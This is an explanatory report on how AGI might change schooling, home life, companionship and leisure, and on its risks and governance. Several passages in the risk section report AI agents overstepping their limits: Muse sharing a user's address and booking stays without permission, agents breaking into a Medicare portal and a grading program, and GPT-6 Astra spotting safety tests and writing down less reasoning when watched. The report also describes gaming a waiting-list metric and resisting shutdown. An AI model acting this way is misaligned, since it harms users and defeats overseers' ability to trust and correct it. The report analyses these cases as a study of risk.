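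In September 2026 the two largest American school districts announced restrictions on generative AI. New York City announced a ban for pupils in elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students. The Turkish results give some support to these restrictions, especially for young children who are still learning the basics. But a broad ban covers tutors that give hints as well as chatbots that give answers. It also can't stop children from using AI on their own phones, so pupils whose parents choose good tools and supervise their use may pull ahead. Banning tools that give answers, while running careful trials of tutors, would fit the evidence better.

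### What would school be for?

Parents and governments often justify schooling by the jobs it leads to. That reason weakens if AGI can do most paid mental work. Beginners in the occupations most exposed to AI are already finding fewer openings.

Because nobody knows when AGI will arrive, the cautious choice is to keep educating children as before. A child who started school at five in September 2026 will turn 18 in 2039, and serious forecasts of AGI fall on both sides of that year. Someone who studied hard and turned out not to need it would have lost some free time, but someone who never learned to read well or handle numbers because their parents had expected AGI could be in serious trouble if it came late. This is a strong argument for teaching broad basic skills, but a weaker one for long training in a single profession, which depends on that kind of work surviving.

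People also need knowledge outside work. A patient choosing between two treatments has to understand what the AI is telling them, and so does a voter deciding whether to believe a minister. An AGI could explain anything on request, but a person who knew nothing about a subject couldn't tell a good explanation from a persuasive bad one. School also gives children friends, practice in getting along with people they didn't choose, and an introduction to subjects like music or history that they might never have looked for themselves. People still learn the piano although recordings are cheap, and they might study more for pleasure if they had less work to do.

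In *The Case Against Education* (2018), the economist Bryan Caplan argues that most of what graduates gain financially comes from proving to employers that they are clever and hard-working, not from what they learned. If he is right and employers stop hiring people for mental work, students would have little reason to pay for that proof, and many courses would shrink or close. His estimate of the share is disputed, and nurses and engineers clearly do learn things at college. Even so, fewer people would probably spend four years on a business degree if it no longer helped them get a job.

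AGI would affect education differently at different ages. The case for primary school hardly depends on the labour market, since a seven-year-old needs to learn to read and needs somewhere to be with other children. Teenagers are a harder case, because much of their motivation now comes from exams and the prospect of a job, and schools would have to find something to replace it. Universities have the most to lose, particularly those that sell their degrees mainly as a way into office work.

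## What would AGI change at home, in relationships and in free time?

Americans aged 15 and over spend about two hours a day on housework and five on leisure, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, and AGI could change both. Among the large technology companies, Meta has described how in the most detail. In the essay it published in August 2026, Mark Zuckerberg promises everyone a personal agent that works "24/7 on your behalf" across health, money, home and relationships.

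### What a personal agent needs

Zuckerberg already uses such an agent. It monitors his sleep, watches him exercise and gives him feedback. Each weekend it plans a recipe for him to bake with his daughter, orders the ingredients and makes suggestions while they bake. He expects people to use their agents on any device, including glasses, which he thinks will keep them "present in the moment". Meta would offer free versions to billions of people and sell extra computing power through a continuous auction.

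He argues that the auction would keep prices as low as possible and direct computing power to whatever people collectively find most valuable. But what people bid also depends on how much money they have. Someone who bids $5 to have a holiday film edited would beat someone who can afford only $2 for help fighting an eviction. The system's fairness would therefore depend on how much the free version can do.

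Meta (2026) introduced its first personal agent, Muse, in the United States in September. Muse isn't AGI, but it can book travel, fill in forms and negotiate bills, and it keeps working after its user closes the app. By mid-November people had downloaded it more than 10 million times, according to Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface*.

Even helping with the baking requires a lot of information and access. To choose a recipe, the agent needs information about the child's tastes and allergies, what is in the cupboard and when the family is free. To buy the ingredients, it needs an account with a shop and a way to pay. To make suggestions during the baking, it needs a camera or microphone in the kitchen. The family has to trust it to account for the allergy every week and to keep whatever the camera or microphone picks up private. An agent that managed their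 savings would need far more information and could do much more damage.

Early users have found that they can easily give an agent more freedom than they meant to. Matt Robb, a content creator in Toronto, let Muse sell a computer keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. KSL's *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share* describes how Muse made a deal, gave the buyer Robb's home address and sent the message "Yep, I'm here!" when the man arrived late at night. Robb knew nothing about it, and later learned that he had chosen "always allow" when he connected Muse to Marketplace. In another case, a Meta employee complained that Muse had booked a non-refundable Airbnb stay without permission.

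Meta relies heavily on approvals to prevent such mistakes. A separate agent, the Sentinel, checks everything Muse tries to send over the internet, and Muse is supposed to ask its user before doing anything sensitive. Meta's *Muse Now Available in the UK* (2026) explains that users must approve every purchase but can give lasting permission for other tasks. The more often an agent asks, the less time it saves, so many people will probably choose "always allow", as Robb did.

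An AGI should need fewer approvals, because it would understand that nobody wants a stranger at the door while they are out. It would still make some mistakes, and somebody would have to pay for them. Meta's terms of service currently hold users responsible for what Muse does.

### Privacy, advertising and delegation

Reuters worked with staff at Signal, an encrypted messaging service, and the AI Now Institute, a research group, to test whether Muse could read private messages. It could on an Android phone, through its permission to see notifications, and on a Mac, through tools that Apple provides for people with disabilities. Apple has since blocked this method on Macs. An iPhone blocked the same requests during the test. Meta described the problems as isolated incidents and said Muse can reach other apps only through permissions people explicitly grant. Even if so, someone who lets an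 agent see notifications may not realise that this includes the text of encrypted messages.

The people who wrote those messages had no say. Veronica Rivera, a security researcher at Georgia Tech, told the Associated Press that an agent reading your inbox also reads what your friends and family sent you. Meta says it doesn't link information about people who don't use Muse to any Meta account, or store it in a way that would reasonably let the company identify them. Meta uses users' interactions with Muse to improve its AI unless they turn this off, but excludes interactions that contain private messages such as emails.

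Smart glasses extend the problem to people in the same room. The Los Angeles Times article *Meta’s new wearables bring an AI agent, cameras and fresh privacy concerns* (2026) reports that more than 70 people have sued Meta over its existing glasses. One lawsuit alleges that contract workers training AI saw intimate images. Meta denies the allegations and says it filters the data to protect people's privacy.

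Meta's main business is advertising, which makes many people doubt its promises. Osmonbekov recalls in *Zuckerberg’s vision for an AI assistant is far more intimate than ChatGPT* (2026) that the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica improperly obtained the data of up to 87 million Facebook users. Meta says it doesn't share users' Muse conversations with its advertising systems, and Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reports that Muse has no ads. But Zuckerberg has said Meta might eventually take a small cut of transactions, according to NDTV Profit's *Zuckerberg Says Meta's New Muse Wearables Bring 'Personal Superintelligence' Within Reach* (2026).

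A commission could distort an agent's choices more than an advert would, because the user might never see the alternatives. Suppose two insurers offer the same cover for $600 and $620, and only the more expensive one pays a commission, of 5%. If Muse chose that policy, Meta would earn $31 and the user would pay $20 more. There is no evidence that Muse does this. But the privacy group EPIC's *Meta's Mass Data Collection Is Not A-Muse-ing* points out that the word "agent" can wrongly suggest a duty to act in the user's best interest. Legislators could create such a duty, like the one a lawyer owes a client.

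Meta's strongest answer to privacy concerns is a planned version of Muse that encrypts all of a person's data with a key only that person holds, so that even Meta can't read it. In September the company said it would introduce this by the end of the year. But encryption wouldn't stop an agent from giving a stranger its user's address. British regulators are watching what Muse does in practice. TechRadar's *'Privacy must be built into consumer-facing agentic products'* reports that Meta agreed to a voluntary monitoring scheme with the data protection regulator and made its terms fairer after talks with the competition regulator.

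Sherry Turkle, who founded MIT's Initiative on Technology and Self, raised an objection that better privacy settings wouldn't resolve. She told Osmonbekov that Zuckerberg's vision would "delegate things that other people savor", and asked what the AI was doing in that kitchen that a loving father couldn't do or wouldn't want to do. She said most parents are struggling to find more time with their children.

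Zuckerberg says agents will free up time for the things people enjoy, and in his example he still does the baking. Few parents would mind having an agent order the flour. Turkle's objection is more convincing when applied to the agent's suggestions during the baking, because working out why a cake has sunk is part of baking together. Families will differ in how much they want to delegate, and an agent that is always listening makes it easy to delegate more than they intended.

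### Can AI be good company?

In a representative sample of 2,028 British adults, a third had used AI for companionship, social contact or emotional support in the past year, mostly through general chatbots such as ChatGPT.

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), a joint study by MIT and OpenAI, Fang, Liu and colleagues asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. By the end, participants were slightly less lonely on average but socialised slightly less. Because everyone used a chatbot, the study can't show whether the chatbot caused either change.

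Voice users were less lonely and less dependent on the chatbot than text users who spent the same time on it, but these advantages faded with heavy use. People who had personal conversations ended up slightly lonelier, but less dependent, than people who chose their own topics. People who spent the most time with ChatGPT each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. They chose how much to use it, so feeling lonely or withdrawn may have led to the heavy use, rather than the reverse.

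Trials with control groups have found that chatbots have little lasting effect on loneliness. The University of British Columbia's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes an experiment there with 296 first-year students. Each day for two weeks, they either texted another student, talked to a supportive chatbot or wrote a one-sentence diary entry. Only those who texted another student became less lonely. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared a companion chatbot with word games over three weeks and found no significant difference in loneliness or social health.

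Other evidence is more favourable. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), participants who used a chatbot daily for a week felt less lonely after each session. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a research review, cites a six-week study in which students who used a wellness-oriented companion reported better wellbeing than students who did not. The findings differ partly because the studies measured effects at different times. The Canadian students also felt better just after talking to the chatbot, but were no less lonely after two weeks.

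The best evidence on dependence comes from Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They adjusted the internal workings of a language model to make five versions, from cold and formal to very warm, and randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one of them every weekday for four weeks. At first people rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to four points. Meanwhile, users of the warmer versions became more attached and felt sadder when conversations ended. Compared with discussing politics with a cold version, discussing personal matters with a warm one led about one more person in every 11 to want the AI more while liking it less.

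Neither warmth nor memory of earlier conversations improved people's emotional or social health, so an AGI that remembered everything would not necessarily be a better friend. Developers often train models on people's ratings of single conversations, which would favour warmth even though people later tire of it.

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) followed users for much longer. The researchers surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service with chatbots that play friends, partners and fictional characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those still heavily engaged with chatbots spent less time with other people in person and had lower wellbeing, though the associations were small. The researchers measured time with people and later chatbot use in the same survey, so they can't tell which came first.

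An AGI would be funnier, more perceptive and better informed than these chatbots, and it might help isolated people more than students, who are surrounded by potential friends. But the Canadian chatbot already showed more empathy than the human partners. Ruo-Ning Li, who led the study, suspects that it fell short because people couldn't give it anything in return. More intelligence wouldn't change that unless people came to believe that the AI needed their care.

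### What the forecasting panel expects

In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel how AI would affect people in the United States over the next 20 years.

| Expectation | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's overall impact will be positive | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |
| People will become better at solving problems | 72.7% | 69.8% | 48.6% |
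| People will become better at making difficult decisions | 58.3% | Not given | 36.9% |
| People will become worse at forming meaningful relationships | 68.4% | 50.9% | 66.7% |

Among the public, 39% expected people to become worse at making difficult decisions, slightly more than the share who expected them to improve. The institute also asked about creative thinking, but its written summary gives no percentages for it.

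The answers on problem solving may depend on whether respondents imagined people working with or without AI, which made a large difference to the Turkish pupils' results. Relationships are the only subject on which experts are as pessimistic as the public. But AI scientists have no special knowledge of friendship, and most of the randomised trials found no change in loneliness, so they give only weak support for that much pessimism.

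### Housework depends on robots

An AGI without a robot body could plan dinner but could not wash the pan. Handling household objects is hard for machines, partly because they have so little data to learn from. Language models learned from an enormous amount of text, but no comparable record exists of physical skills such as how hard to grip a wet glass. Developers often have to collect this data by having people operate robots remotely.

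Home robots would also need to be very reliable. A robot that picks up 200 objects a day and succeeds 99% of the time would fail twice a day. At 99.9% it would still fail about once every five days, and some of those failures would be dangerous, such as breaking a glass near a toddler.

In April 2025 the start-up Physical Intelligence showed robots tidying kitchens and bedrooms they had never seen before, though they often made mistakes. That October the company 1X began taking orders for Neo, a humanoid robot for the home, at $20,000 outright or $499 a month. When Joanna Stern of *The Wall Street Journal* tried it, a person controlled it remotely throughout, and the robot took five minutes to put three things in a dishwasher. Fable 5.2's results with a simulated robot suggest that software has since improved.

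Lehdonvirta and colleagues (2023) asked 65 AI experts in Britain and Japan how much of the time people spend on domestic tasks could be automated within ten years (by about 2031). The average answer was 39%. Estimates for individual tasks ranged from 21% for physical childcare to 59% for grocery shopping, with washing dishes at 47%.

AGI could speed up home automation by designing better robots and writing their control software. Factories would still have to build the robots, and families would have to be able to afford them. A $20,000 robot that lasts five years costs about $11 a day before repairs. That is cheap if it replaces two hours of housework a day, but too expensive for most of the world's households.

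Even good robots might free less time than people expect. Vanek (1974) found that full-time American housewives spent about as many hours on housework in the 1960s as in the 1920s, despite washing machines and vacuum cleaners. One reason was that families began to expect cleaner clothes and homes. If a robot makes it easy to change the sheets every day, some families will start doing that.

Personal care is harder still, because a mistake can injure someone and the person has to accept being touched by a machine. James Wright's *Robots Won't Save Japan* (2023) describes a care home that tried three kinds of robot, including one for lifting residents. The robots created more work for the staff than they saved, and carers stopped using the lifting machine within days because it was slow to move between rooms. A more capable robot might do better, and some people would rather have a machine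 than a stranger help them in the bathroom. Others would miss talking with a carer, who may be the only person they see that day.

### Days without paid work

If AGI did most paid work and people still had an income, they would have far more free time. No society has lived like this, but unemployed people, pensioners and lottery winners provide some evidence.

When paid work became scarcer around the 2008 recession, Americans spent about half of the lost working time on leisure, mostly sleep and television, and about 30% on unpaid work at home (Aguiar, Hurst and Karabarbounis, 2013). Unemployed people are usually less satisfied with their lives than people with jobs. But Knabe and colleagues (2010), who asked Germans to reconstruct their previous day, found that the two groups enjoyed their days about equally. The unemployed felt sadder than the employed during the same activities, but could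 do more pleasant things while the others worked.

Part of the unhappiness of unemployment seems to come from failing to do what others expect. Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb (2014) found that unemployed Germans became much more satisfied with life when they reached retirement, although they had no job before or after. People don't generally expect pensioners to work. If AGI left most people without jobs, being out of work might carry as little shame as retirement does now, so today's unemployment is probably too bleak a guide to how they would feel.

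Retirement resembles an AGI economy more closely, because it combines free time with an income and social approval. Eibich (2015) found that retirement improved Germans' mental health, apparently because they had less stress, slept longer and exercised more. But Fitzpatrick and Moore (2018) found that American men's death rate rises by about 2% at 62, when many of them claim a pension and stop working. Pensioners also have decades of work behind them, and often friends from it, whereas a 20-year-old who had never had a job would have to find friends and a routine elsewhere.

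Lottery winners show what people do when they need money less. Cesarini and colleagues (2017) found that Swedish winners' yearly earnings fell by only about $1,100 for every $100,000 they won. In a later study, Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020) found that large prizes made people more satisfied with their lives for over a decade, with smaller effects on happiness and mental health. But these winners could keep their jobs if they liked them, and their friends still worked during the day, which might not be the case in an AGI economy.

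Hussam and colleagues (2022) separated the effect of work from that of money by giving some Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh a weekly payment and others a job that paid the same amount. The job improved wellbeing much more than the money alone, and two-thirds of those with jobs were willing to keep working for a time without pay. A refugee camp offers little else to do, so the benefit may have come from having any worthwhile activity. In a rich country, clubs, sport, study or volunteering might provide the same benefit, but people would have to organise these activities themselves.

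### Would it matter if machines did everything better?

The philosopher John Danaher welcomes the end of work because, he argues in *Automation and Utopia* (2019), most jobs are bad for the people who do them. He worries more about what automation would do to the rest of life. If AI makes the discoveries and solves the social problems, people's efforts would no longer produce the results they care about. A medical researcher could still enjoy biology as a hobby, but patients would no longer need her results.

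Danaher's preferred answer is a life built around games and other invented challenges. He draws on Bernard Suits, who defined playing a game as a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. A golfer could carry the ball to the hole, but the purpose is to get it there with a club. A machine that putts perfectly doesn't spoil the game, because the golfer still faces that challenge.

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom imagines a more extreme future in which technology has solved every practical problem. Much leisure would then lose its purpose too. People would have less reason to exercise if a pill kept them fit, or to spend an afternoon choosing curtains if AI knew their taste better than they did. Parents might wonder whether a machine could raise their children better. Bostrom still thinks such a life could be very good, with great pleasure, rich experiences, activities that people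 do for their own sake, and goals they set themselves. Traditions and other people would also give them reasons to do things personally, such as writing a letter to a grandmother who wants one written by her grandchild and not by an AI.

The philosopher Susan Wolf argues that a meaningful life needs projects that are worthwhile as well as absorbing. On her account, games look like a poor substitute, because someone can be completely absorbed in solving sudoku without doing anything worthwhile. Thomas Hurka argues in *Games and the Good* (2006) that doing something difficult has value even when its goal is trivial. If he is right, a climber achieves something valuable by reaching the summit on foot, even though a helicopter could have taken her there.

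Most people already live knowing that others can do nearly everything better than they can. Amateur runners keep running even though Olympic champions are faster, and children don't want more qualified parents. This is a good reply to the fear that being second best makes life pointless. It is less comforting to people who find purpose in being needed, because today's amateur runner is still needed at work, perhaps as a nurse or an electrician. For a long time, though, AGI would fall well short of creating Bostrom's solved world, and people would still need one another for care, company and physical help.

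People are most likely to keep feeling needed by their friends and family, who often want them in particular. The companion studies matter here too, because if people increasingly take their troubles to an AI, their friends will have fewer chances to help and so to feel needed.

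## What could go wrong, and who would decide?

A system that matches people at most cognitive tasks and runs as thousands of copies could do far more damage than a personal agent that gives a stranger its user's address. It might act against its makers' intentions, help someone who means harm, or serve a small group so well that the group no longer needs anyone else. For now, the companies that build these systems mostly decide how much risk to take.

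### Loss of control

Developers train a language model by rewarding results that score well, because they can't write a goal directly into it. The model may learn to pursue something slightly different from what they intended. If a hospital tells an agent to shorten its waiting list, the agent could arrange more operations or delete patients' names. Both would count as success if the score depends only on the length of the list.

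A more capable system has more ways to reach the wrong goal. Obtaining passwords, using more computers and preventing people from switching the system off help with almost any goal. A system could therefore end up working against people without hating them or feeling anything.

Milder cases have already happened. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the government didn't hear about it until September. According to Information Age, the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express, citing a METR investigation, reports that during a training run that summer, a group of OpenAI agents attacked computers unrelated to their task and tried to break into the program that was grading them. Amodei warned in September that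 within 6 to 12 months, slightly more capable agents with the same faults could take over the internet through a network of hijacked computers.

None of these incidents came close to a takeover, and several happened because someone had set up a test badly. They also seem to be rare. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs in July and found that Claude had hacked three organisations, or about one for every 47,000 runs. To cause a disaster, a system would have to hide what it was doing, obtain a lot of computing power and survive many people's efforts to stop it. Even most researchers who worry about such extreme dangers think they are a few years away, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

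This is a good reply as long as developers can tell which systems are safe, but that is becoming harder. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra recognised about half of its safety tests as tests, so its good behaviour in those tests proves little. It also wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. OpenAI released the model even though the testers had warned that they could not judge its safety.

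### Misuse

Few people want to kill on a large scale, and few have the skills to do it. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that one person in a million has the desire and one in 100,000 has the skills. If the two are unrelated, a world of eight billion people contains 8,000 who want to do it, but probably none of them can. If AI gave everyone the skills, all 8,000 could do it. Lowering the skill required could therefore matter more than any change in people's intentions.

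The writer Noah Smith considers engineered viruses the most serious danger. Introducing Fist and Khan's *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* on his blog, he sees a substantial chance that AI-designed viruses will kill most people within a decade or two. He thinks it may hardly matter whether a lone individual, a cult or an AI agent is responsible.

Zuckerberg's essay for Meta gives the main reason for doubt. People have been able to make harmful compounds for decades but have rarely done so, and he thinks governments can control physical materials more easily than knowledge. The case of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo partly supports his argument. It had money and trained scientists, yet its attempt to spread anthrax in 1993 harmed nobody. But the attempt failed partly because the cult used a harmless strain, a mistake an expert adviser could have corrected. Two years later, the cult killed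 more than a dozen people with nerve gas on the Tokyo underground.

Hacking needs only a computer, so controls on materials do nothing to stop it. Misuse of AI is therefore likely to become a serious problem in hacking first, though a cyberattack would usually kill far fewer people than a pandemic.

### Concentration of power

Governments and companies serve ordinary people partly because they depend on them. Workers can strike, taxpayers supply the money, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could remove these reasons one at a time without anyone planning it. A government that raised most of its revenue from data centres would lose little of it if its citizens stopped working. If AI also ran its offices and weapons, the government would no longer need officials and soldiers who could refuse orders. People's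 losses of power could reinforce one another, because the owners of AI could use their wealth to gain political influence and then weaken the rules that protect everyone else. Gubrud made a similar point about armies in the 1997 paper that first used the term AGI.

Governments can serve people whose work they don't need. Most pensioners do no paid work, yet governments in rich democracies take great care not to upset them, because they vote. Norway's government still answers to its citizens despite its huge oil income. But pensioners live among workers whom the state needs, and Norway was a democracy long before it found oil. Many governments that grew rich from oil without strong democratic institutions are much less responsive to their citizens. Rights and elections may well survive AGI, but countries would be wise to strengthen them while governments still depend on people's work.

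People could also hand decisions to AI voluntarily. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz quotes an Axios report that industry executives object to a view they say is common inside Anthropic, that humanity should give up some decisions to superintelligent systems. Anthropic's competitors have an interest in saying the view is common there, and Jan Leike, a safety researcher who joined Anthropic in 2024, rejects the idea. Mowshowitz sees no good plan for keeping people in charge of superintelligence except not building it.

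### Would it help to give everyone access?

Altman writes that either a handful of companies will control superintelligence or its power will be spread among people, and that OpenAI wants to put general AI in as many hands as possible. Zuckerberg sees wide access as the foundation of safety. He argues that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win in court even when they were in the wrong, but if everyone had one, the better case would win more often than it does today, when one side can often afford much better lawyers. He also argues that a single person with a superintelligent hacker could break into almost anything, but if everyone had one, they would use it to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems.

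The lawyer example is persuasive because a court is designed for a fair contest, in which each side can answer the other and an independent judge decides who wins. An attack on a hospital's computers has no judge, and the attacker chooses when to begin. The attacker also needs only one serious weakness, so the hospital has to fix them all. If AI fixed 99% of 1,000 weaknesses, ten would remain.

Defence can be slow even when defenders have the same AI as attackers. If AI designed a remedy for a new virus, testing and manufacturing it could still take months, as with the Covid-19 vaccines, and the virus could spread meanwhile. Zuckerberg partly accepts the problem, and proposes that developers give the government unfinished versions of new models, along with engineers, so that it can secure critical systems before the public gets access. He also expects superintelligence eventually to make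 most of the world's software provably secure. That could give defenders a lasting advantage in computing, but it wouldn't protect them in the years before then.

People can also use an AI system without controlling it. Meta, for example, decides how to train its agent, what it costs and when to withdraw it. In Chan and Ortutay (2026), *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*, Matt Lane of the campaign group Fight for the Future agrees with Zuckerberg that open-source AI is important, but says that only Meta would benefit if everyone used Meta's systems. People who download an open model do gain control over it, but they can also remove its safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies.

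According to Zuckerberg, the balance could also fail if an AI improved itself and got 100 times as much intelligence from the same electricity. If it ran on 1% of the world's computing power, it would slightly outweigh all other AI combined (1 × 100 against 99). He proposes devoting most computing power to people's own goals, and hopes that several laboratories will reach this stage at about the same time. But in this example, leaving people 99% of the computing power wouldn't be enough unless they also got the improvements quickly.

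Billions of agents wouldn't necessarily keep one another in check, either. If they were copies of the same model, they could all have the same fault. Wide access is a good remedy for some kinds of concentrated power, but it makes misuse easier and does little about loss of control. Altman allows for more exceptions than Zuckerberg, saying that OpenAI may at times have to trade some empowerment for more resilience.

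### Who decides now

The chief executives of the leading companies have broad power to decide which models to release, as Meta's Mark Zuckerberg acknowledges. He is giving Meta's independent directors the power to approve safety criteria and check each release against them, although he still controls the company.

On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) describes a one-page promise to monitor models, check that the monitoring works and accept outside evaluations. President Trump called the approach "self-policing". *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala, 2026) notes that the accord creates no legally binding rules.

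Some binding rules exist elsewhere. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. But a company can write a plan to satisfy the law and follow a different one. Mowshowitz points out in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic already has one framework for California and another of its own.

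Outside evaluators depend on the companies' permission. According to Mother Jones, Anthropic has said it is giving six METR staff access similar to an employee's, but the company also decided which of METR's evidence the public could see. A bank, by contrast, can't choose its examiners or edit their findings.

Companies sometimes hold back. In September OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised safety concerns. But a company that waits may lose customers, investors and staff to one that doesn't. Rodriguez notes that since 2025 OpenAI's safety framework has allowed it to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar protections, and that the company's new principles omit its old promise to stop competing with a careful rival close to AGI.

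### Amodei's proposals for pacing

In July, employees of the leading companies urged the American government to support international work on ways to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Their open letter, reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, didn't ask for an immediate slowdown.

Amodei did so in September, with support from Altman, Hassabis and Musk. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that Trump refused, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's state-run *Global Times* called the plan an attempt to hold China back. On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined what an American law might require:

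- Companies would assess the risks before training, using or releasing a powerful model, and would report serious incidents publicly.
- Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test models, and a regulator could block dangerous ones.
- Independent evaluators would work inside each company.
- Companies would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.
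- Companies would have to improve safety and security before training or releasing models beyond certain levels of ability.

Amodei considers a general pause neither feasible nor desirable. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are large, and that careful developers can make it safe.

He also announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. As an experiment, the company will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research to make models more capable. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers have moved from capabilities work to safety and security, and more than 100 other employees will follow.

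The AI Futures Project estimates that the delay itself would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). One likely reason is that smaller-scale research continues at Anthropic and other companies haven't stopped.

Waiting after every new AI model has a larger effect because the delays add up. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model and finds that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Even a 60-day wait would delay it by only about four months, because researchers could keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. In September, Amodei had hoped for an extra year or two.

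These estimates depend on one group's assumptions about how AI speeds up research. They also measure only time, and six weeks could still be valuable if Anthropic used them to make its models much harder to steal. But outsiders can't easily check the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date, and that the company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October share filing.

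Lifland thinks that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slower progress. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so he wants a pause as soon as possible, followed by an attempt to negotiate an international agreement. Verifying compliance with an agreement would be difficult. The New Indian Express compares the problem with the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the air but not underground, where other countries couldn't reliably detect them. From outside, a data centre training a better AI looks the same as one answering users' questions. Inspectors would probably need access to the chips or the buildings.

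### Is this regulatory capture?

Regulatory capture happens when an industry shapes the rules to suit itself, often by keeping out competitors. Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, used the phrase to describe Amodei's November plan. He had made the same accusation against Anthropic a year earlier. In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, Albergotti (2025) replied that Anthropic's leaders weren't faking their fears.

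They could be sincere and still benefit. If testing a model cost $10 million, Anthropic would hardly notice, but a start-up with $20 million in the bank might have to close. Legislators can reduce this danger by exempting small developers. The waiting period is harder to explain as regulatory capture, because it would mainly restrict the companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic. Its details still matter, because a regulator that relied on the leading companies for staff and tests might come to see safety as they do.

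### Proposed laws and agreements

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The magazine Reason argues that it would criminalise some of today's AI. The bill's reach depends largely on its definitions, and researchers who have argued over the meaning of AGI for two decades are unlikely to agree quickly on a legal test for superintelligence. Casar has also called for a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI, but judges would still have to decide how much human involvement would exempt a project.

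The FRONTIER Act, a proposal from one Democrat and one Republican, is more modest. Mowshowitz explains in *AI #179 Part 2* that it would turn state requirements for safety plans and incident reports into federal law and add an emergency power to shut systems down. It would also permanently prevent states from enforcing their own versions. Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed.

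On 30 November Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed that countries agree on a "Manchester Compact", a set of principles on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. He plans to pursue it when Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The G20 has the advantage of including both the United States and China, but it works by consensus and its declarations aren't legally binding.

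| Measure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| White House Accord | Signed by six companies; voluntary |
| Amodei's five principles | An outline for legislation; Anthropic follows parts of it voluntarily |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Introduced; not law |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced; not law |
| Manchester Compact | Proposed; no agreement yet |

Both American bills will lapse when the current Congress ends in January unless it passes them first, though their sponsors can reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both houses. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects this to improve the chances of regulation, which has largely stalled under the Republicans. A bill would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each house to override his veto.

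### What the public thinks

In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast, including majorities of both parties, while 8% said it was developing too slowly. In a September Quinnipiac poll, 73% said they were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

Neither result shows how many people would support a ban. Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast might be satisfied with a 60-day wait, and someone can be concerned about a disaster without thinking it likely. But the general mood doesn't depend on the wording of one question. Our World in Data compared five surveys in November and found that in each one, more Americans were negative about AI than positive.

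In a 2026 Ipsos survey of 32 countries, people in Asia and Latin America were more excited about AI, while those in Europe and North America were more nervous. Burnham will need support from both groups of countries, but a government whose voters are excited about AI has less reason to accept limits on it.
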